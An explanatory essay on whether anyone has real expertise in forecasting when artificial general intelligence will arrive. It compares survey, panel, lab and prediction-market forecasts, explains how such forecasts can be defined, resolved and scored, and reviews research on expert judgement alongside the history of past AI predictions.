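# Are there experts on AI timelines? Forecasting artificial general intelligence without a track record

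## What is an AGI timeline forecast, and who makes them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. An AGI timeline forecast is a date by which someone expects AGI, or a probability for each of several dates. AI researchers, company executives and experienced forecasters all publish such forecasts, and their dates differ by decades. Nobody has yet scored one of these forecasts against an outcome that rival forecasters accept, so it is hard to say whose dates deserve more trust, if anyone's do.

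### The spread of current forecasts

One carefully worded forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who have forecast accurately in tournaments, mostly on questions about the next year or so. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would exist, defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the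 superforecasters. Both dates assume that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecaster in each group put the chance of that at 80%.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. It asks them when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, and their combined answers put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. This was still the most recent large survey when Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in early 2026, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

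People closer to the leading laboratories forecast much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues describe laboratory leaders who place AGI one to four years from early 2026, or between 2027 and 2030. The AI Futures Project, a group that builds quantitative models of AI progress, forecasts similar dates. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI.

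The 2026 edition of investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ends its list of predictions with only "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction comes with no definition.

### How much of the gap is about words

AI Impacts asked other researchers in the same survey about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median was 2116, 69 years after the median for HLMI. The gap is odd because, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* observes, an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. Perhaps some respondents pictured a world in which people still do certain jobs, such as being a priest, or perhaps they hadn't thought about the question for long.

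Even forecasters with good records give different timelines depending on how the question defines AGI. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reviewed forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with the term defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a particular Atari game quickly. In a survey just after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, or to transform the world about as much, would exist by 2070. A journalist could therefore report that a superforecaster from that tournament expects AGI around 2060 or thinks it unlikely by 2070, depending on which question the journalist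 picked.

Forecasts that use the same term may still define it differently. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an earlier group of volunteer forecasters whose median for HLMI was 2030, 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts median. But their definition only required HLMI to beat people at every *cognitive* task. The difference in definition can't explain the whole gap, because the two groups also differed in who took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the volunteers as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

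Shared definitions would not end the argument either. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Reading a forecast

A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" gives one year, but a forecaster spreads probability over many years. The median is the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that the panel recognises AGI before 2100. If AGI came in 2041, it would be nine years earlier than the headline date, but it would not especially surprise that expert.

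LEAP's 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so its unconditional date is later. An 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, multiplied by a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if so, gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which on LEAP's numbers happens sometime in the later 2050s. This is a rough estimate, because medians of separate answers don't strictly multiply. Still, comparing LEAP's 2050 directly with AI Impacts' 2047, which has no such condition, makes the LEAP panel seem to expect AGI sooner than it does.

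How a question is asked also affects the answers. Researchers can give respondents a probability and ask for the year ("by when is there a 50% chance?") or give them a year and ask for the probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

### Resolving and scoring

To score a forecast, somebody has to decide what happened, which forecasters call resolving the question. They try to fix the rules for this in advance. AGI forecasts use roughly three approaches. The "advanced AI" question in the 2022 tournament relied on a list of tests. Another question in the same tournament relied on the judgment of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, asking whether he would affirm that AGI exists. LEAP relies on a vote of its own panel.

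Each can go wrong in a different way. A system might pass every test on a list and still be unable to hold down an office job. A judge or a panel can apply common sense, but then the forecaster is partly predicting other people's opinions. This is easy to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier LEAP report after readers found an error involving this kind of question, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

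Once a set of questions has resolved, one standard check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70% chance is well calibrated at 70% if seven of them occur. AGI arrives only once, so nobody can show calibration on AGI itself, only on other questions.

The Brier score is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the question is whether AGI, by some agreed test, will exist by the end of 2027, and Ana says 50% while Ben says 5%. If it doesn't, Ana scores 0.5² = 0.25 and Ben scores 0.05² = 0.0025. If it does, Ana still scores 0.25, but Ben scores 0.95², or about 0.90. A forecast near 0% or 100% therefore scores much better than a 50% forecast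 if it is right and much worse if it is wrong.

### The candidates for expertise

Five kinds of people and institutions have some claim to be worth listening to on the date of AGI.

AI researchers understand the technology, and a survey of thousands of them is less skewed than a sample of a few enthusiasts. But a researcher can build a career on one family of algorithms without thinking hard about how fast the whole field is moving, and the answers about HLMI and full automation don't suggest that many respondents had thought hard about it.

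The leaders of AI companies see new systems before outsiders do. They are also raising money on the promise of those systems, and someone who thought AGI was a century away would be unlikely to end up running a company to build it. 80,000 Hours says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

Superforecasters have a record of scored forecasts, which the other groups mostly lack. That record comes from short-range questions, largely about politics and economics, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence the skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates.

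Specialists who build timeline models have usually spent far longer on the question than anyone answering a survey, and they publish their assumptions for others to criticize. But many of those assumptions are judgement calls. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier, largely because of one outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Three months before, that speed-up had less than a 4% chance even under their most aggressive model.

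Prediction platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts from anyone who wants to take part and update the result continuously. One Metaculus question on AGI had received more than a thousand forecasts by the time 80,000 Hours reviewed it, and in December 2024 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031. However, these forecasters tend to be unusually interested in AI. The question's definition of AGI is also awkward because it includes robotic skills that office work doesn't need and leaves out the ability to complete a long project.

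The groups overlap. Eli Lifland, lead author of the November update, also helps lead Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record on shorter-range questions. LEAP puts several of the groups on one panel, and in this case the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were only three years apart.

### Three different doubts

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, begins its review by wishing for experts who could say when AGI will arrive, and says there aren't any. It then says there are "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". These are different claims, and arguments about timelines often treat three separate claims as one.

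One view is that there are no experts on AGI timelines, meaning that if someone scored all the forecasts properly, no group would reliably do better than other informed people. This might be true, for instance if the date of AGI depends on discoveries nobody can foresee. But it is a strong claim and needs its own argument.

A more modest claim is that experts on AGI timelines may exist but nobody can identify them. Hadshar comes close to this, finding little evidence on whether superforecasters or subject specialists are likely to be more accurate.

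The weakest claim is that nobody has been tested. Sarma and colleagues say that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration", which is plainly correct about the date of AGI. It doesn't follow that all the forecasters are equally ignorant. A new surgeon who has never operated is untested, but is still a better bet than a passer-by. Whether anything in AI forecasting is evidence of competence, as the surgeon's medical degree is, is a separate and harder question.

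Waiting ought at least to cure the lack of a test. It may not, because people already disagree about whether AGI is here.

### Has it already arrived?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said "AGI has arrived". This was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

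In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, rejected OpenAI's claim. He predicted that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, and offered to eat his hat if it didn't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney also rejected the claim, arguing that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward.

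The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test, and compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. Astra is very strong in some areas. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on whether the software around the model preserved its reasoning between steps. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Results like these could satisfy a definition that requires a system to do "most" tasks but fall well short of one that requires "every" task.

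Some people think AGI arrived before September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that it came with the first large language models, because they were general even when they weren't very good. He and Peter Norvig published this view in 2023. Musser contrasts it with Joscha Bach's view in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

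People disagree about whether AGI arrived several years ago, arrived this autumn, or has yet to arrive. A forecast can still be scored if the forecaster chose a definition and a judge beforehand. LEAP's question, for example, stays open until most of its panel says AGI has arrived, whatever Brockman thinks. "AGI 2027" specifies neither a definition nor a judge, so at the end of 2027 Brockman could mark it correct and Walsh could mark it wrong without either misreading it. The same is true of forecasts that AGI is decades away if they don't say what would count as AGI.

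## How can an expert be recognised when no outcome has been settled?

A forecast with a clear definition and an agreed judge can be scored, but perhaps not for decades. Until then, someone choosing between forecasts of 2027 and 2050 mostly has to choose which people to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied the general problem, in which a layperson who can't judge the subject has to decide which of two apparent experts who disagree is more credible.

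Goldman distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of "expert". In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence on a subject and what prominent people in the field think of it. In the strong sense, an expert also has largely true beliefs about the main questions and can work out correct answers to new ones. AGI timelines certainly have experts in the weak sense, since plenty of people can explain how the big surveys differ, how the main models work and what critics dislike about them. It is much less clear whether any of these people know better than others when AGI will arrive.

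### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A layperson can look at the experts' arguments, at how many other experts agree with each of them, at what other experts think of their competence, at their interests and biases, and at their track records.

It is difficult for a layperson to judge forecasters by their arguments because a layperson usually can't check the premises. If one forecaster says that AI trained mainly on short tasks will soon manage month-long projects, and another denies it, a layperson can understand the claim but can't test it. Goldman thinks a debate between the two can still be informative, because a forecaster who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered. But a fluent speaker can seem more knowledgeable without being so.

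Counting the experts who hold a view can mislead because experts copy one another. Goldman proves this with probability theory. Suppose Ana has a 60% chance of believing that AGI will arrive by 2035 if that is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. Her belief then doubles the odds that it is true. Ben reads Ana's newsletter and agrees with her beliefs 80% of the time, whether she is right or wrong. The chance that both believe the claim is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if it is true and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 if it is false. The ratio is still two to one, so Ben's agreement adds no evidence. If Ben had worked the question out separately and was as reliable as Ana, the chances would be 0.36 and 0.09, and the odds would rise fourfold. Ben's agreement is extra evidence only if he is more likely to agree with Ana when she is right than when she is wrong. AI forecasters often study the same data and read one another's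 reports, so thirty who agree may provide far less evidence than thirty independent forecasters would.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners award a doctorate when they think the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they themselves accept. If the examiners are wrong about the fundamentals, the candidate probably is too.

An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If a layperson knows that only one of two experts has a reason to slant the answer, they can reasonably prefer the other. This works less well when a whole field shares a bias, for example because everyone in it depends on keeping the same funders excited.

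### Why a track record counts for most

Goldman thinks a track record may be the layperson's best evidence. Someone who can't judge a subject may still be able to check an expert's past answers, because the same question can be hard at one time and easy at another. In 2001 an ordinary person could only guess whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and find out. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a layperson can conclude that the astronomer has a method that works, even without understanding it.

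Repeated success is hard to explain by luck, especially when each question has many possible answers. A single correct forecast of the date of AGI would be weaker evidence of expertise. The AI Impacts survey polled 2,778 researchers, so at least one researcher's median estimate will probably fall on the right year, almost whatever year that is.

Track records also make credentials and recommendations useful as evidence. Once laypeople have confirmed that some experts are reliable, they have grounds to trust the students those experts train and the colleagues they recommend. A medical degree is evidence of competence because generations of patients have been treated by doctors who hold one, and the results could be observed. Nobody has yet earned trust in this way for predicting when AGI will arrive, so being trained or recommended by an AGI forecaster doesn't provide the same grounds for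 trust on that question.

People can trust an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130 because the same method has already predicted many other eclipses. Similarly, there could be good evidence that someone is an expert on when AGI will arrive, even though it hasn't arrived yet. That evidence would have to come from settled questions that call for the same method.

### Which tasks produce experts?

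Psychologists have studied when experience improves people's judgement and when it only makes them more confident. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. Researchers had found flawed judgement in clinical psychologists and impressive skill in physicists, partly because the two jobs present such different problems. Shanteau found good performance among astronomers, chess masters, livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

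Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made excellent decisions in seconds. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on when intuition can be skilled. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and people must be able to learn those clues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

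*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) condenses this research into ten task features that favour good judgement. Predicting when AGI will arrive has few of these features, while forecasting AI over the next year has many. Short-run forecasts often concern benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems.

| Feature that favours good judgement | Dating AGI | Forecasting AI over the next year |
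|---|---|---|
| The subject stays the same | No. Methods, budgets and laws can all change before AGI arrives. | Partly. New models appear, but there is less time for surprises. |
| The question concerns things, not behaviour | Mixed. Chips are things, but investors and governments also affect the date. | Mixed. A score describes a system, but a company decides when to release it. |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | No. They disagree about whether AGI already exists. | Usually. They can all read the same score. |
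| The problem is fairly predictable | Unknown. | Partly. This year's score is a guide to next year's. |
| People expect some errors | Yes. | Yes. |
| The task repeats | No. AGI arrives once. | Yes. A forecaster can answer dozens of questions a year. |
| Feedback is available | Not until a judge rules, perhaps decades later. | Yes, within months. |
| Objective analysis is possible | Partly. Analysts can measure spending on chips, but not how much computing AGI needs. | Largely. |
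| The problem divides into parts | Yes, but some parts are as hard to check as the whole. | Yes. |
| Decision aids are common | Forecasters have models, but nobody has tested one on an AGI date. | Forecasters have trend lines, which they can compare with results. |

The most important unknown is how predictable the arrival of AGI is. Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasting offers almost no reliable clues. They cite Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts, in which educated, experienced experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. If AGI depends mostly on steady growth in computing power, predicting its date may be more like engineering. If it depends on an unforeseen discovery or a war over chip factories, the task is more like the forecasting Tetlock studied. Forecasters also disagree about which of these AGI depends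 on, so a layperson can't use predictability to choose between them without first taking a side.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was often right about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them. A forecast that AGI is close could have a milder version of this effect if it persuades investors to fund work that brings AGI closer, making the forecaster look more perceptive than they were.

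Kahneman and Klein's conditions are about intuition, but specialists who build timeline models are calculating, and calculation can work without intuition, as it does when astronomers predict eclipses. Kahneman and Klein accept that formulas can beat people where clues are weak, because a formula applies the same weights every time. But they add that anyone building such a formula needs confidence in the list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A formula for loan defaults can meet these requirements because a bank has thousands of old loans. Builders of AGI models have no past arrivals of AGI to learn from, so they have to supply many of the weights by judgement, and the doubts about expert judgement apply to their models too.

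Short-run AI questions meet the conditions for learning much better than long-run ones. Skill at answering them could therefore develop, and outsiders could detect it, though some people get good feedback and fail to learn from it. It is uncertain whether such skill would extend to forecasting the date of AGI. Kahneman and Klein point out that weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and that financial analysts who can judge a company's prospects can't necessarily tell whether its shares are cheap. They warn that success on short-term tasks can make professionals overconfident about long-term ones. A forecaster's confidence is therefore little help to a layperson, whether the forecaster is sure that AGI is two years away or fifty.

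### Substitutes for a track record

The essay *Evaluating expertise* describes three ways to assess an expert. One is to look only at past accuracy and ignore how the expert thinks. Another is to defer to other people who are good at judging such experts. The third is to look for the qualities that make experts accurate, which is useful when there is no record yet. But the obvious way to identify those qualities is to study people who already have a record of accuracy. Most substitutes for a track record have this problem.

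Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has pointed out that no existing credential fits the question of when AGI will arrive. A university could start awarding doctorates in AGI forecasting, but neither its first examiners nor the people who appointed them would have a tested ability to predict the date. A doctorate in machine learning shows knowledge of how AI systems work, which should help with some parts of the problem, but nobody has measured how much it helps with predicting the date.

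Publications are similarly limited as evidence of expertise. Reviewers can check whether a paper on AI timelines meets the field's standards of argument and method, and they can catch statistical mistakes, but they can't check whether its predicted date is right. A paper on image recognition has passed a stricter test, because its system had to work, but that test didn't measure skill at forecasting AI timelines.

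Peer esteem is a good way to identify experts in some jobs. Kahneman and Klein describe how firefighters recognise the best commanders, saying that a fire wouldn't have spread so far if one of them had been there. Firefighters can judge this because they have watched many fires and seen the results, whereas AI forecasters who admire a colleague's sense of timelines have seen the colleague's reasoning but not the outcome. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn that it is dangerous to treat a style of reasoning as the standard for expertise. A community that likes detailed quantitative models will esteem the people who build them, while one that distrusts such models will esteem the doubters, and each can then cite its own esteem as evidence that it was right.

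The quality of a forecaster's argument is better evidence, but mostly of a lack of expertise. A layperson can notice that someone never defines AGI, gets the arithmetic wrong or gives incompatible answers to the same question. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) tested a more formal version, an index of expertise that uses only the internal properties of a person's answers, with no external standard of truth. A similar check is possible for AGI timelines without waiting for AGI. The 69-year gap between AI researchers' dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour is a sign of weak expertise. Passing such a test shows much less than failing it, because a forecaster can give consistent answers that are wrong, such as saying every year since 1970 that AGI is twenty years away.

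Judging the substance of an argument is harder. Two forecasters may both reason carefully and define their terms, yet disagree about how much computing power AGI needs. A layperson could judge which argument is better only with a well-founded view on that question, and would then have little need for the experts.

A financial stake can make a forecaster more or less credible. An executive whose company is raising money on the promise of AGI has an interest in predicting early dates, and a researcher whose career depends on a rival approach may have an interest in predicting late ones. Goldman's advice to prefer the unbiased expert helps only if there is one. Someone who bets on a forecast loses money by being wrong, so a bet shows that the forecast is sincere, but sincere people can be badly wrong. Nobody can infer a date for AGI directly from stock prices either. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023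 discussion published by Habryka, the forecaster Ege Erdil said it was fairly difficult to tell what market prices would look like if investors did expect AGI soon.

### A parallel with moral experts

Philosophers have a similar debate about moral expertise, where no future event will settle who was right. In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview with Pierson and Gibert, the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath says there is nothing wrong in principle with deferring to another person on a moral question. If moral questions have correct answers, some people may be better at finding them. But those people are difficult to identify because, McGrath argues, we have no independent check on moral judgement. To find out whether a supposed expert is usually right, we need the correct answers, and to get those we have to rely on our own moral judgement or somebody else's.

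Cholbi, another philosopher, argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on which moral theory is true. Similarly, a layperson has to know roughly how AGI will come about before knowing who is qualified to predict when it will arrive. People who understand chips and training costs are the ones to ask if computing power is the main thing holding AI back, but their knowledge is much less useful if AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

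Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, offers a way to identify moral experts without checking their answers. People facing a hard moral decision gather facts, look for their own biases and talk to others because they expect their later selves to judge better as a result. Moral philosophers do more of this, and they also have training in argument, a literature to learn from and colleagues who look for mistakes. Lohmar argues that it would be odd if all this preparation left them no more reliable than the average person.

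Applied to AGI, Lohmar's argument is a reason to trust people who have spent years studying timelines over people who answer a survey in ten minutes. This is a reasonable starting point, and it applies equally to specialists who predict early and late dates. But Tetlock's experts were well prepared too, and they predicted distant events no better than newspaper readers did. Preparation helps only when the available evidence bears on the answer. Lohmar also thinks moral philosophers are unlikely to have a special bias strong enough to cancel their advantages. This is harder to assume about AI forecasters, because people who already think AGI is close have more reason to spend years studying when it will arrive.

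Unlike moral philosophers, AGI forecasters make some claims that can be checked independently, such as forecasts about next year's AI systems. McGrath's problem applies in full only to the claims that nobody can check yet, including forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

### Three forecasters who had done the reading

Oliver Habryka invited Erdil (then at the research group Epoch AI), Ajeya Cotra (then at Open Philanthropy) and Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) to spend three hours discussing timelines in writing. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Habryka asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063.

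Kokotajlo and Cotra agreed on much of the method. Both estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI and when developers would have that much, treating better algorithms as a reduction in the amount needed. Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement was lower by a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He thought developers could train AI mostly on short tasks and add a little training on long ones, while Cotra expected more obstacles. Kokotajlo also thought transformative AI would probably arrive while developers could still scale up quickly by buying more of the available chips, and Cotra thought it would probably arrive later.

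Erdil doubted the method itself. He gave a 50% chance that, thirty years later, he would think a model of this kind had captured all or most of what mattered. He said he would more or less agree with Cotra if he were sure of the model. If it was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. His median therefore overstates his disagreement with Cotra. He put half his weight on something like Cotra's forecast, which gave a 50% chance by about 2036, so he must have given at least roughly a 25% chance by then (0.5 × 0.5).

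Although the three disagree, one of them may have understood something that the other two missed, just as one doctor in three may make the right diagnosis. So Armstrong and Sotala go too far when they argue that if experts with the same skills and experience reach opposite conclusions, the conclusions can't come from the skills and experience, and we should discount them. Still, a patient who can't tell which doctor is right gains little from that doctor's diagnosis.

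The disagreement shows that hundreds of hours of study are not enough to make a forecaster accurate. Two of the three medians, 4 and 40 years, are 36 years apart, so at least one will be wrong by 18 years or more whenever AI becomes able to do those jobs. This example doesn't show how common such disagreement is, since Habryka invited these three because they disagreed. The disagreement also isn't a reason to expect AGI late. Someone who concludes that nobody knows and plans as if AGI were forty years away has in practice chosen Erdil's median.

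Cotra decided whom to trust by comparing people's earlier views with what had happened since. She counted Kokotajlo among a small group who had been more right than she was in 2020 about how developers would build advanced AI and how fast it would progress. She gave most weight to someone she called Carl, who seemed to have been right most often when they disagreed. Checking views against events kept this peer esteem from being circular, but she did it from memory, without scored questions, and the evidence was mixed. She had expected more powerful AI products by 2023 than appeared, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had overestimated how eagerly companies would pursue the fastest route to AGI.

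Both had already changed their minds by the time of the discussion. Cotra had come to see language models trained mainly on short tasks, plus some tinkering, as the default route to advanced AI, rather than one of several as in 2020. Kokotajlo now relied less on comparisons with the human brain. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which gives a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. That is close to the even odds he gave in 2023 for about the same date, although it is a group's range for a slightly different question.

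All three agreed that they would move to substantially earlier dates if AI became much better at transferring what it had learned, for example by training on one genre of video game and then quickly picking up another. GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 come close to this. But its score depended heavily on the software around the model, so Erdil could reasonably ask how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

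## What do past predictions of human-level AI show about experts?

AI researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. People who doubt that anyone is an expert on AI timelines often cite this history. Their best-known evidence is a 2012 analysis of 95 predictions, but a spreadsheet error produced its finding that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's.

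### Early misses

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this line to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

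Muehlhauser went back to the original texts and concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype of that era. In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as face-to-face services and work in rough physical surroundings. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was describing anything like HLMI. This is only a partial defence, because people can keep a comparative advantage in jobs that machines can also do, and Simon did say that machines would be able to do all of them.

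Minsky denied saying it, which is a better defence. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". The journalist, Brad Darrach, was a careless reporter. He misspelled the name of the robot he was profiling and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Even without these two quotations, the founders' record is poor. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

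But the founders' views may not have been typical of their field. In a 1972 survey that Muehlhauser describes, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. The most popular answer was correct on almost any definition, since the 50 years ended in 2022. But it was also the safest answer, because it covered every date after 2022, and more than half of the respondents gave a shorter timeline.

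In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus judged AI's prospects better than the field's founders had. In a scathing critique of AI research, he predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compare his critique with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. The conference organisers thought that ten people working for a summer could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The organisers included people who had designed computers and programming languages and knew from experience what was feasible. Dreyfus had no background in AI, but he correctly identified ambiguity and context as problems that the programs of his day would be unable to handle.

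Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a sensible reader in 1965 would have had good reasons to trust the wrong side, so credentials can mislead. But the case is not a reason to prefer outsiders, because they chose Dreyfus for his fame and add that most predictions by outsiders are wrong. Dreyfus also went too far when he argued that nobody could work directly towards intelligent machines with digital computers.

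### Ninety-five predicted dates

Armstrong and Sotala needed a larger collection of predictions to see how experts do in general. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

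The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, which he called the "median" estimate. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, so "between 2020 and 2060" would become 2040. If someone named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and if a source reported several experts' opinions, he used the middle one. Some people had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one. Armstrong used their dates unchanged because the collection had about equal numbers of each. He also had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" described a range or a deadline.

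This procedure makes the predictions look more comparable than they are. Some people name the year by which they think human-level AI is more likely than not, and others name the year by which they are nearly sure of it. They also define human-level AI differently. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes two researchers whom an interviewer asked about AI "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took this to mean AI that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do, whatever it can accomplish. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs.

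Armstrong and Sotala found that the predicted dates were scattered. Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years, and seven of the 95 predictions were for after 2100. There was some clustering in how far ahead people placed human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 33 they classed as non-expert, 13 (39%) did. The collection also included 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI, and a graph of how far ahead these had placed it resembled the graphs for the other two groups. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no category of predictor stood out and that there was no sign that experts added anything.

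Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the theory failed.

### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala published their data, which allowed Grace (2016) to find a mistake four years later. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, she noted that the spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert, but it had one for how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts, which suggests that the label had been misread as a record of who was an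 expert.

"Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave a date without further justification and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. The other 33 predictions came from experts who used a model or an argument and from non-experts who used anything except expert opinion. Both groups therefore included experts and non-experts, so it isn't surprising that they looked alike.

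Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were in both groups, because each had made several predictions and only some of them were labeled as expert. Grace also found people who seemed misclassified. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who had quoted Minsky in *Life*, counted as an expert.

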